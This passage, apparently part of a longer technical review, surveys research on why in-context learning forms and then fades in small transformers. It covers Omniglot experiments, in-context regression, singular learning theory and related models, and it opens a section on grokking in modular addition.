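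After ICL had gone, the final networks still answered the training sequences perfectly but scored poorly on the IWL test. They did better on a modified version of that test in which the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even when it was next to the wrong character. This suggests that something other than pure memory had replaced ICL.

### The hybrid strategy that replaces ICL

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) reproduced the rise and fall in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The dataset had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and a fixed, pretrained encoder turned the drawings into vectors. Each sequence contained only two labeled drawings and a query, and one of the labeled drawings always showed the same character as the query.

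The team used four kinds of test sequence, called evaluators. In the examples below, training always paired character X with label 24, Y with 25, P with 31 and Q with 47.

| Evaluator | Context | Query | Answer scored as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 |
| IWL | P 31, Q 47 | X | 24 |
| CIWL | P 24, Q 47 | X | 24 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 |

Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is a hybrid strategy in which a network uses associations stored in its weights to pick the right label from those in the context. The network succeeds on the CIWL evaluator but fails on the IWL evaluator, where the correct label is absent from the context. In the drinks example, it would answer "tea" for Ada whenever tea appears in the list, even if it is listed as Bo's drink, but could not answer "tea" if the list contained only milk and juice.

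The two strategies give different answers on the Flip evaluator. Copying the label next to the matching drawing gives 25, which scores as correct, and choosing the label that training paired with X gives 24. Accuracy near 100% therefore means ICL dominates, and accuracy near zero means CIWL does. For every evaluator except IWL, the researchers compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50%.

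Early in training, ICL dominated. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could do both ICL and CIWL, and its accuracy on the Flip evaluator fell below 50% and continued toward zero. By the end, ICL had faded and accuracy on the CIWL evaluator was 98.7%. Pure IWL hardly developed, and even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL evaluator reached only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among the 12,800 labels.

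The layer 2 heads carry out CIWL by attending from the query to the label that training paired with the query's character, wherever that label appears, and copying it to the output. To confirm the copying, the researchers tested each head with the other layer 2 heads switched off. They forced its attention toward one label or the other, and the network's answer changed to match. No head learned to attend to the right label perfectly. The researchers suspect that the eight heads store the 12,800 associations in an overlapping way, so sharpening one head's attention can disrupt how it works with the others.

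### Layer 2 stays while layer 1 changes

At the peak of ICL, the network contained an ordinary induction circuit, in which layer 1 marked each label with the drawing before it and layer 2 used these marks to find the label to copy. As CIWL took over, the layer 1 heads at each label stopped attending to the preceding drawing and attended to the label itself. The layer 2 heads changed little and still compared the query with whatever layer 1 had written at each label. Singh and colleagues believe that layer 1 now turned each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, so the same comparison in layer 2 would find the right label without using the preceding drawing. They could not verify this explanation directly.

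The researchers did verify where the change took place, by combining weights from different checkpoints. They inserted the layer 2 and output weights from the end of training into every earlier checkpoint. After an initial flat stretch, these hybrid networks reproduced the whole course of the original run, including the rise and fall of ICL, even though their layer 2 came from a network that no longer used ICL. When the researchers instead fixed the embedding and layer 1 at a chosen checkpoint and gave layer 2 its later weights, the network's behavior stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The move from ICL to CIWL therefore happens almost entirely in layer 1.

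The induction circuit as a whole is thus a transient mechanism, but its parts did not become idle. The layer 2 heads count as repurposed if the behavior in question is ICL, since they now serve CIWL, but as retained if it is labeling the training sequences correctly, since the network needed them for that both early and late. The layer 1 heads also have a new use. An attention pattern disappeared, and the experiments found no leftover part that still wrote information about the previous drawing to no effect.

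### Why ICL forms at all

Competition for layer 1 can explain why ICL fades, but not why it appears in a network that will end up with CIWL. To investigate, Singh and colleagues trained the same network on sequences that reassigned the labels at random each time, so that only ICL could work. Surprisingly, the loss stayed on a plateau for a long time. ICL had emerged much more quickly on the original data, where the network could also learn CIWL.

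The shared layer 2 explains the difference. When the ICL-only training was repeated with layer 2 and the output weights fixed at their final values from the standard run, which ended with CIWL dominant, ICL formed quickly. An induction circuit needs several parts to work at once, and when layer 2 is already in place, only layer 1 has to learn.

Those final weights might have been useful because ICL had once shaped them. To rule this out, the team trained another network on sequences like those in the CIWL evaluator, where the network could never copy the label beside a matching drawing. They then took layer 2 from various checkpoints in this run and again trained the rest of the network on ICL-only data. Layer 2 weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed ICL to form, whereas earlier and later ones did not. While developing CIWL, layer 2 had therefore passed through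 a form that also suited ICL, even though ICL had not shaped it.

Whether ICL appeared also depended on how far CIWL had developed. When the researchers switched an early checkpoint of the CIWL-only run to the original data, ICL appeared for a while and then faded. When they switched a later checkpoint, after CIWL had fully formed, ICL never appeared. Similarly, no ICL emerged on a smaller dataset of 1,600 characters with five drawings each, possibly because the network could learn the stored associations too quickly for ICL to develop.

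Singh and colleagues therefore give three conditions for ICL to appear temporarily. It must lower the loss on the training data. It must be close to the path that leads the network to CIWL. And it must develop quickly compared with CIWL, or CIWL will already occupy layer 1. They call the relationship "coopetition", a term from game theory for rivals who also cooperate, because the two strategies share layer 2 and compete for layer 1.

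They also describe "backwards hysteresis", in which a later strategy affects the development of an earlier one. This happens because CIWL's slow learning begins while ICL is forming, and the same gradient steps prepare layer 2 for both. The effect doesn't depend on CIWL's eventual success.

The team also ruled out the possibility that the random starting weights happened to be close to an ICL solution. They identified the three heads in layer 1 that ICL relied on, then trained again from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout. ICL still emerged, slightly later than before.

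### A toy model of the two strategies

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a loss function with four adjustable vectors: a, b, c and d. Each has a target value, written a₀, b₀, c₀ and d₀. ICL needs a, b and c, and CIWL needs d, b and c. The vectors b and c therefore stand for the shared layer 2, while a and d stand for the two rival uses of layer 1. The error of each strategy is

E(ICL) = ‖a₀ ⊗ b₀ ⊗ c₀ − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

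E(CIWL) = ‖d₀ ⊗ b₀ ⊗ c₀ − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, which here contains every product of one entry from each of the three vectors. If any one of the vectors is badly wrong, the whole product is wrong, just as a circuit fails when one of its parts is missing. The total loss is

L = (E(ICL) + μ) · E(CIWL) + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

Because the model multiplies the errors, reducing either one lowers the loss. The last term raises the loss when a and d are both large, and α sets the strength of this competition. The constant μ gives CIWL its long-run advantage. Perfect CIWL brings the first term to zero, while perfect ICL still leaves μ · E(CIWL). The researchers set both α and μ to 0.1. They gave a, b and c 20 entries each but d 160, because longer vectors take longer to learn.

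The gradients show why ICL comes and goes. Apart from constants that adjust for the size of the vectors, the gradient for a is

∂L/∂a = E(CIWL) · ∂E(ICL)/∂a + 2α‖d‖² · a

While CIWL is poor, E(CIWL) is large and the first term moves a toward its target. The vector a is short and is learned quickly, so ICL appears. Meanwhile, d continues to be learned slowly, because μ keeps the factor in front of E(CIWL) above zero even when ICL is perfect. Once d has been learned and E(CIWL) is close to zero, the first term is too weak to maintain a, and the second term shrinks it to zero.

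If μ is zero, the outcome reverses because the pull on d disappears once a is well learned, and the competition term then eliminates d. In simulations with 12 random starting points, ICL was transient when μ was 0.1 and persisted when μ was zero, although a few runs never left the initial plateau.

The researchers designed the model to produce transience, so the transience it produces is weak evidence that it describes the real network. The model's CIWL error also rose briefly just as ICL neared completion, then fell again, which they had not expected. When they looked again at the transformer's loss on the CIWL evaluator, they found a similar bump.

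### Training data that makes ICL last

The toy model also suggested a way to preserve ICL. Since ICL is the faster strategy, it should last if CIWL has no long-run advantage. The researchers reasoned that ICL requires a harder comparison because it matches the query with a different drawing of the same character, which changes from one sequence to the next, while CIWL matches the query with a label that never changes.

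They removed this handicap by placing the query drawing itself in the context, next to its label. Each character still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was as hard to learn as before. ICL now persisted, and accuracy on the Flip evaluator stayed near 100% once it got there. The same change worked in the larger, 12-layer transformer from 2023, where ICL showed no sign of declining during the run. Without the change, ICL in that network was declining by the end of the run but had not yet disappeared.

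This result refines a 2023 conjecture by Singh and colleagues that ICL loses because attention always puts a little weight on the wrong positions, so copying is never quite as certain as memory. But CIWL also copies through attention, so this imprecision alone cannot give it an advantage over ICL. The success of identical drawings suggests that much of the difference came from variation between drawings.

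### Does earlier ICL explain the dependence on layer 1?

CIWL does not require two layers. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the same data, and it learned CIWL just as well but never showed ICL. Yet the fully trained two-layer network depends heavily on layer 1.

The researchers measured this dependence by removing layer 1's output from one type of input to layer 2 at a time. Accuracy on the CIWL evaluator fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when layer 2 computed its keys without layer 1's output, and to 59.3% when it computed its values without it. For the queries, accuracy fell only to 95.4%. Removing layer 1's direct contribution to the output left accuracy almost unchanged, at 98.5%.

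The network's dependence on layer 1 comes closer than any other result in these experiments to needing a historical explanation. CIWL, its present strategy, could in principle work without that layer, yet the network passes information from layer 1 to the keys and values of layer 2, as an induction circuit does. Perhaps these connections formed for ICL and CIWL then reused them. Even then, layer 1 would not be vestigial, because removing its input to the keys or values lowers accuracy most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. It is still unknown whether the network would have come to depend on layer 1 if it had never used ICL.

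The CIWL-only run weakens the historical answer. Its layer 2 could support ICL for a time even though the run's data never permitted ICL, so a layer 2 that works well with layer 1 can evidently develop without an earlier ICL phase. The question remains open because a layer 2 that can use layer 1's output may not depend on it, and the researchers reported the dependence only for the standard run.

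In an experiment that comes closer to a direct test, Singh and colleagues trained a network on the original data but prevented the layer 1 heads from attending to the previous token. ICL never formed, and CIWL developed on nearly its usual schedule. They did not report how much accuracy the finished network lost when layer 2's keys and values lacked input from layer 1. If it lost as much as the normally trained network, earlier ICL could not be the reason for the dependence. A much smaller loss would support the historical explanation.

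One comparison offers weak evidence that ICL has a lasting effect. The final layer 2 weights of the standard run could still support ICL, whereas those of the CIWL-only run lost this capacity after about 32 million sequences. But the training data also differed, because the context always contained a drawing of the query's character in the standard run and never did in the CIWL-only run. The researchers attribute the lost capacity to specialization on data that rewarded only CIWL. Testing the network with blocked previous-token attention could distinguish the two explanations, because it saw the standard data but never had ICL.

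The dependence may also have an ordinary cause. Layer 1 writes into the residual stream from the first training step, so layer 2 always learns with that output among its inputs, and each gradient step adjusts both layers together. The one-layer network can solve the task without a second layer, but layer 1 may still contribute to the solution that the two-layer network learned. If layer 1 turns labels into typical drawings, it is still useful, which would explain why removing it is so harmful.

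### Other small networks

ICL, or something close to it, also fades in networks with quite different circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences in which each element is one of ten states. Each sequence was generated by one of K fixed Markov chains, so the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A network can estimate these probabilities by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also works for a new chain, or it can recognize which of the K chains it is seeing and use probabilities stored in its weights.

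With fewer than about 94 chains, the network never acquired the two-layer counting strategy. With somewhat more, it acquired that strategy and later replaced it with the stored probabilities. The replacement took longer as the number of chains grew, and from this trend the researchers estimate that it would never happen above about 7,000 chains.

This network kept the opposite part of the induction circuit from the one that survived in Singh's experiments. Layer 1 attended to the previous state under both strategies, while layer 2 switched from searching for earlier occurrences of the current state to averaging over the whole sequence. The average identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed that other chain. The stored probabilities still require information about pairs of neighboring states, so the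 previous-state attention remained useful. The part of an induction circuit that survives therefore depends on what the replacement strategy can use.

ICL can also be transient in a one-layer transformer. In an appendix to *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) report training one with an MLP to classify points on a sphere. Each context contained 30 labeled points in five classes. They trained the network on a fixed number of ways to divide the sphere into classes and tested it on new ones. With two divisions, the network memorized them immediately. With 4, 8 or 16, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in kernel machines, which have fixed features and cannot form circuits.

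ICL does not always fade when a network has an alternative. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which ICL persisted or coexisted with IWL when both could perform equally well.

### Does ICL fade in large language models?

In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had documented the loss of ICL in a large language model. No published study of pretraining checkpoints appears to have shown a general loss since then. They suggested that the great variety of words and their skewed frequencies might delay it. Another likely reason is that text constantly introduces new names and facts that no earlier training could have stored, so using the context continues to lower the loss. In the Omniglot experiments, by contrast, stored associations could eventually take over the task. (Individual induction heads in language models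 can change their role, but that need not reduce the model's overall ability to use context.)

Chan and colleagues reduced in-context learning in Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, by fine-tuning it to memorize particular data. This shows that memorization can displace in-context learning in a real language model, but not that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

The closest evidence from pretraining concerns words that a model has never seen. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) examined checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained to fill in missing words. The researchers gave the models sentences of the form "The dog is happy" but replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors. They then used a simple classifier to identify the noun's position from the model's internal activity. Because the vectors were random, the noun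 could be identified only from context. The classifier's accuracy rose sharply early in pretraining and fell back to chance by the end.

The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B when it had to complete arguments such as "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where the answer is Z. When a token the model had never seen replaced X, accuracy rose early in training and later fell below chance. Accuracy on arguments that used ordinary letters for all three terms kept improving as training continued, until it was nearly perfect.

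Anand and colleagues did not trace this loss to a particular circuit, so it isn't clear that a mechanism disappeared. The vectors for familiar words also change during training. In a small network trained on an artificial version of the noun-adjective task, these vectors formed clusters far from the random ones, and the network lost its ability to handle random vectors at about the same time. A circuit that uses context might therefore still exist but fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Resetting the word vectors every 1,000 steps preserved the ability, whereas raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little difference. L2 regularization had protected ICL in the Omniglot experiments, so the ability may have been lost for different reasons in the two cases.

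Anand and colleagues quickly gave GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the missing ability by fine-tuning it for 2,000 steps while replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors. Its accuracy on the arguments with an unseen term rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed. Fine-tuning on the same text without the random vectors did not help. The quick improvement fits the idea that much of the necessary circuitry was already present, but the model might have learned it from scratch.

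For familiar tokens, most of the available evidence suggests that in-context learning grows during training. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints with prompts that define made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows how to say "big one" with one invented word and asks for "big many" with another, "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", and a model that copies the ending of the nearest example will answer "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot have memorized them.

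In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, the nearest example at first had more influence than the word "many" in the question. The word overtook it at some point between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the correct form without a list of candidates at about 3.6 trillion. The tendency to copy the nearest example faded, and a more demanding use of context replaced it. Yang and colleagues found partial reversals in other models. OLMo-2-13B shifted early and then briefly shifted back, and in SmolLM3 the nearest example later regained some of its influence.

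## Why training builds a mechanism it later drops

The rise and fall of in-context learning (ICL) raises the questions of why training builds ICL first if a better solution exists, and why training later replaces ICL if it works. Each question is easy to answer alone, but neither answer covers both. Networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones, which could explain why a simple mechanism forms first. Training lowers the loss, which could explain why a more accurate mechanism eventually replaces it.

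Singh and colleagues answered both questions for their Omniglot network by showing that ICL was useful, formed fast and lay close to the path to its successor. Other groups have looked for a more general explanation, mostly in tasks simple enough to write both solutions as formulas.

### Two solutions to one regression problem

In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues proposed a task of this kind, in-context linear regression. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each sequence follows a hidden rule, also called a task, which is a list t of eight numbers. The sequence consists of 16 pairs of an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and an output y = t · x + noise. The network must predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Before training, the researchers draw M tasks at random from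 a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and build every training sequence from one of them. The number M is called the task diversity.

One solution is ridge regression, which ignores the fixed set of tasks. It fits a task to the pairs in the context by least squares, with a penalty that keeps the estimate small:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The rows of X are the earlier inputs, Y contains the earlier outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method does better than ridge on tasks drawn from the whole Gaussian distribution, so ridge works as well on new tasks as on old ones.

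The other solution stores the M training tasks, weights each by how well it fits the context, and averages them:

t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ / Σ wₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Σ (y − tₘ · x)² / 2σ²)

This memorizing predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, but it does worse on other tasks. Like the hybrid strategy in the Omniglot network, it uses the context to choose among things stored in the weights.

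For example, suppose a task is a single slope, the training set contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and σ² is 0.125. After one pair, x = 1 and y = 2.2, ridge estimates a slope of 1.96 and the memorizing predictor estimates 2.92. If the sequence came from the training set, its slope is probably 3 and the memorizing predictor is nearly right, but if it came from a new task with a slope of 2, ridge is nearly right.

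Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps at each of many values of M. To see which solution each network used, they measured its error on new tasks and compared its predictions with those of the two formulas.

| Training tasks (M) | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the memorizing predictor |
| 6 and 8 | A partial move toward ridge, then memorizing |
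| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge, then memorizing |
| 182 and 256 | Toward ridge, then partly back, ending between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge, with no departure by the end |

The researchers call the pattern at intermediate task diversity "transient ridge". Error on new tasks began to rise later when there were more training tasks. It was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. The models were trained without weight decay, so weight decay cannot have removed ridge.

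They also recorded each network's predictions at about 2,200 checkpoints and reduced them to two dimensions. As M rose toward the threshold, the paths to the memorizing predictor bent further toward ridge. This method can produce similar bends from random motion, so the researchers trust the bends only because they coincide with the changes in error on new tasks.

### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge with singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible weights. After n samples, the learner's belief in the region around a solution u depends on a quantity called the free energy:

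F(u) ≈ n · ℓ(u) + λ(u) · log n

Here ℓ(u) is the average loss, log is the natural logarithm, and λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The coefficient is roughly the number of weights that must be set precisely for the solution, and it is low if many changes to the weights barely change the loss. The learner favors the region with the lower free energy. Because n grows much faster than log n, the most important factor shifts from complexity early on to loss later.

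Let Δℓ be the amount by which ridge's loss exceeds that of the memorizing predictor, and Δλ the amount by which the memorizing predictor's complexity exceeds that of ridge. Then

F(memorizing) − F(ridge) ≈ Δλ · log n − Δℓ · n

The learner favors ridge as long as this difference is positive, meaning n / log n is less than Δλ / Δℓ.

Suppose the loss gap is 0.01 and the complexity gap is 20, so that Δλ / Δℓ is 2,000. At 1,000 samples, the complexity term is 138 and the loss term is 10, which strongly favors ridge. At 10,000 samples, the terms are 184 and 100. They are equal near 20,000 samples, where the preference switches, and at 50,000 they are 216 and 500. Around the switch, the odds go from 100 to 1 for ridge to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 samples. Halving the loss gap would delay the switch to about 43,000 samples.

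Raising the task diversity should shrink the loss gap and make the memorizing predictor more complex relative to ridge. A large set of tasks resembles the Gaussian distribution it came from, so the two predictors give similar answers, but the memorizing predictor has more tasks to store. With very few tasks, the memorizing predictor is both simpler and more accurate, so the learner never favors ridge, while with many tasks, training ends before the learner would switch from ridge to memorizing.

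To check this, the researchers estimated each finished network's complexity by sampling weights close to its own and measuring the average rise in loss. The loss gap shrank as M grew, as expected. The memorizing networks' complexity rose with M and passed that of the ridge networks at about the task diversity where transience began. It stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because these networks only approximated the memorizing predictor. Much of the transient range lies above 32 tasks, so the measured complexities cannot explain why the turn kept coming later there as M grew, and the shrinking loss gap would have to explain it alone.

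A finished network may also be a poor guide to the solutions that mattered halfway through training. When the researchers estimated complexity at earlier checkpoints, it jumped around the time the networks turned away from ridge at some of the lower intermediate diversities, as the theory requires. At the higher intermediate diversities, complexity fell in all the networks around the same time, which may have hidden any such jump.

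### Why does transience stop?

Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Carroll and colleagues say the rule connecting the two is still unknown. The theory also predicts that if the memorizing predictor has even a slightly lower loss, the term n · Δℓ will eventually outweigh the complexity term, so ridge should give way at every finite diversity. In their experiments, however, networks with 362 or more tasks never left ridge.

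The researchers consider several explanations without settling on one. The network may be too small to store so many tasks accurately, and smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds. It may need more training, although near the threshold the error on new tasks reached its minimum long before training ended. The network may also have lost its ability to change, since many weights in a similar network collapsed toward zero at a comparable stage. Finally, gradient descent may depart from the Bayesian rule.

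In the Markov chain task, Gibson and colleagues favor limited storage as the explanation. Their analysis suggests that above the upper threshold of about 7,000 chains, the network cannot reliably store and retrieve any of them. They attribute the lower threshold, about 94 chains, to a race between circuits. The counting circuit forms at about the same time regardless of the number of chains, so with few chains the network memorizes them before that circuit forms.

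Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, doubt that transience stops above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that further training there only brings a network closer to ridge. In regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, Wurgaft's team found that the outputs were approaching both ridge and the memorizing predictor, but approaching the memorizing predictor faster. A network that seems to have settled on ridge could therefore be switching very slowly to memorization. But many of their networks leveled off before reaching full memorization, so the switch might never finish.

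### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues use the same trade-off between loss and complexity to predict what a network will output at each point in training. Their approach, rational analysis, comes from cognitive science and explains behavior as the best response to a problem under given limits. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the memorizing predictor has weight p and the general one has weight 1 − p:

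log(p / (1 − p)) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the loss gap. The exponent accounts for networks learning less from each additional sample as training goes on. C is the complexity gap. To calculate it, the researchers put each predictor's code and stored tasks in a file, compressed the file as far as they could, and raised its compressed size to the power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behavior.

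The formula very closely matched training runs on linear regression, on a labeling task, and on a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Each setting had 11 training runs, and the formula described all 11 with three fitted numbers. For regression, the average R² was 0.97 (1 would be perfect).

This is strong evidence that the formula describes the outputs, but weaker evidence about the cause. A file's compressed size may be a poor measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn. In three of the labeling conditions, the formula worked well only after the researchers multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by five.

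The formula also gives the time of the switch, which occurs when p is one half:

N* = (C / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss would quadruple the time. In the urn task, the time did grow faster than the number of urns, but at the two highest diversities the switch did not come at the predicted time. The formula also cannot explain the networks that leveled off. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes let them go further, but this depended on details such as how gradually training had started.

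The one-layer networks in the urn task also generalized before they memorized, even though they never formed induction heads. An explanation that depends on the parts of an induction circuit therefore cannot cover every case.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied the urn task under another name and derived how much data each solution needs, without fitting any constants. The general predictor counts how often each kind of ball has appeared, adds one to each count, and converts the results to probabilities. The data needed to learn this rule does not depend on the number of urns. The memorizing predictor must estimate a separate set of probabilities for every urn. With D urns, K kinds of ball and n draws in the training data, its loss exceeds the best possible by about

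DK / 2n

With 512 urns and 32 kinds of ball, DK is 16,384, and ten times that many draws would leave an excess of 0.05. The losses of trained transformers closely followed the theory. In this setting, transformers learn the general solution first because it takes less data to learn, which gives a concrete meaning to the vague idea of a preference for simplicity.

### One solution, partly learned

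Turnbull and Simon argue that the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one, so there is no competition between them to explain. They worked this out for kernel machines, which lack circuits, on the same linear regression task.

The memorizing predictor can be broken down into polynomials of increasing degree, which a kernel machine learns roughly in that order. At first, the machine applies the average of the training tasks to every input. Then it learns a component of degree three, which multiplies each earlier input by its output, adds up the results, and applies the sum to the new input. With a long context, this is close to ridge regression, so the machine performs well on new tasks. Components of higher degree then pull its estimates toward the nearest training task, which lowers the error on training tasks but raises it on new ones.

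The higher components depend on how the set of training tasks differs from a Gaussian distribution, whose mean and covariance describe it completely. Adding tasks usually makes the set closer to Gaussian, which shrinks these components. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the shape of the set matters, rather than the number of tasks in it.

One test used a network of fixed random features and just four tasks, arranged in three dimensions so that their average was zero and their spread was the same in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorized the four after a billion samples.

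They also trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer first generalized and then memorized. When the excess kurtosis was cut to 30% of its original value, the transformer began to memorize later, and with no excess kurtosis, it kept generalizing until training ended.

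In this account, ridge comes first because it is the easiest part of the memorizing solution to learn, and it seems to disappear because training adds further parts. But the derivation covers only kernel machines on linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The transformer experiment shows that the same statistics control when memorization starts. It doesn't show that transformers build up their solution from the same polynomials.

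### A separate choice for each input

Bryan Chan and colleagues attribute the change to prediction error alone. Their simplified model contains two predictors and a gate. The in-weight predictor stores an answer for each input, and the in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to labels whose inputs resemble the query. For each input, the gate should select whichever predictor has the lower expected error.

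The stored answer for an input improves with the number of times the input has appeared in training, written Nₓ. With C possible labels, its error can come within about

((C − 1) / 2) · (log Nₓ / Nₓ)

of the best possible. The in-context predictor has an error that more training cannot remove, because its attention always gives some weight to irrelevant labels. Suppose that there are two possible labels and eight labeled examples in the context, one of them irrelevant. With the limit on the sharpness of attention that the researchers use as an illustration, the in-context error cannot fall below about 0.019. If the labels contain no noise, the stored answer becomes more accurate after roughly 130 appearances of the input. ICL therefore comes first on rare inputs and fades as they accumulate.

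A network cannot measure its error on unseen data during training, so the researchers also had to show that it could learn which predictor to choose. Each new sample serves as a small test, because the network predicts the answer before learning from it. The researchers used regret, which is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In their model, ordinary gradient methods keep regret growing more slowly than the number of samples, so the average regret shrinks toward zero and the gate comes to favor the better predictor.

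Transformers trained on an artificial labeling task mostly behaved as the model predicts. ICL faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and it lasted longer with 95 rare classes than with 5. It did not fade when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorization difficult.

One Omniglot result contradicts the model. With the noisiest drawings, the transformer lost ICL even though a comparison network that had to rely on its weights never became more accurate than one trained to use the context. Given these measurements, the model predicts that the gate would have kept ICL. However, the comparison networks are imperfect stand-ins for the two predictors, since the one meant to use the context may have partly memorized the classes too.

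### Observations that would separate the accounts

The kurtosis experiment comes closest to a direct test. A list of 256 tasks takes up about the same space whatever its kurtosis, so complexity as Wurgaft and colleagues define it should barely change. Their formula could still explain the delay if the gap in training loss were smaller for the sets with lower kurtosis. Turnbull and Simon consider the differences between the memorizing predictors too slight to explain when memorization began. Calculating N* for each of the three sets would show whether the formula predicts the delays.

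Another test would be to train the network on some regression tasks a hundred times as often as others. If Chan and colleagues are right, the network should memorize the common tasks while it still uses ridge for the rare ones. The rational formula instead predicts a single switch for all tasks, because it gives the whole network one weight p at each step. A supporter of the trade-off could count memorizing only the common tasks as a third solution, with its own loss and complexity, but would then have to predict when it would appear.

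The network's outputs partway through training could also help tell the two accounts apart. On the rational account, they should lie on a straight line between the predictions of ridge regression and the memorizing predictor. If the network is adding components of increasing degree, its outputs could leave that line. Wurgaft's team found a close fit, so any departures are small, and researchers would have to look for them in what the formula fails to explain.

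### What should remain of the first mechanism

If the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one, training never removes it. The degree-three component still contributes to the final answer, so the mechanism that computes it is retained, not vestigial. Removing the later components from a fully trained network should restore its performance on new tasks. But this reasoning is about the function the network computes, and a transformer might come to compute the same component with different heads.

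In the model of Chan and colleagues, closing the gate would bypass the in-context predictor without removing it. The predictor continues to learn from its own errors even when the gate is closed, so forcing the gate open would bring ICL back. A real transformer, however, trains only on its final output, so once the gate had closed completely, the predictor would receive no gradient to maintain it, and any weight decay would shrink it. The researchers also found that a transformer trained on about a thousand samples attended to the label in the context, while one trained on about a million attended to the query. A gate acting only on the two finished predictions would not require this change in attention.

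On the rational account, the general predictor keeps some influence as long as p is below one, and p was below one in the networks that leveled off. But the formula describes only outputs, and a network can produce an intermediate output without having a separate circuit for each predictor.

The free energy formula compares regions of weight space, so it doesn't show whether a network in the memorizing region still contains idle parts of ridge. Changing such parts would not affect the loss, so they would add almost nothing to λ, and the theory gives no reason for training to remove them. Carroll and colleagues also trained their networks without weight decay, which would have shrunk idle parts. They studied outputs and complexity rather than circuits, so it is unknown whether any of those networks contained a vestige of ridge.

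## Memorization that is removed after grokking

In grokking, a general mechanism replaces memorization, usually because weight decay gradually removes the memorization. This is the reverse of what happens when in-context learning fades. The best-studied case of grokking is modular addition, where researchers know the general mechanism precisely enough to subtract it from the network's output and examine the rest.

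### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but it did not generalize to the other pairs until about epoch 10,000.

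The finished network adds numbers by rotation, much as people add hours on a clock face. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention heads and the MLP combine the points for a and b using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

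sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The output weights then give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single frequency does not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's. This network added the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks trained from other random seeds each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

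### Seeing the two mechanisms separately

Memorization and rotation both answer the training pairs correctly, so accuracy on those pairs cannot show when the network switched to rotation. Nanda and colleagues instead measured two losses, using the five frequencies of the finished network. For the excluded loss, they removed these frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs, which stays low as long as memorization alone can answer them. For the restricted loss, they kept only the rotation terms at these frequencies, so this loss is low once rotation works on its own.

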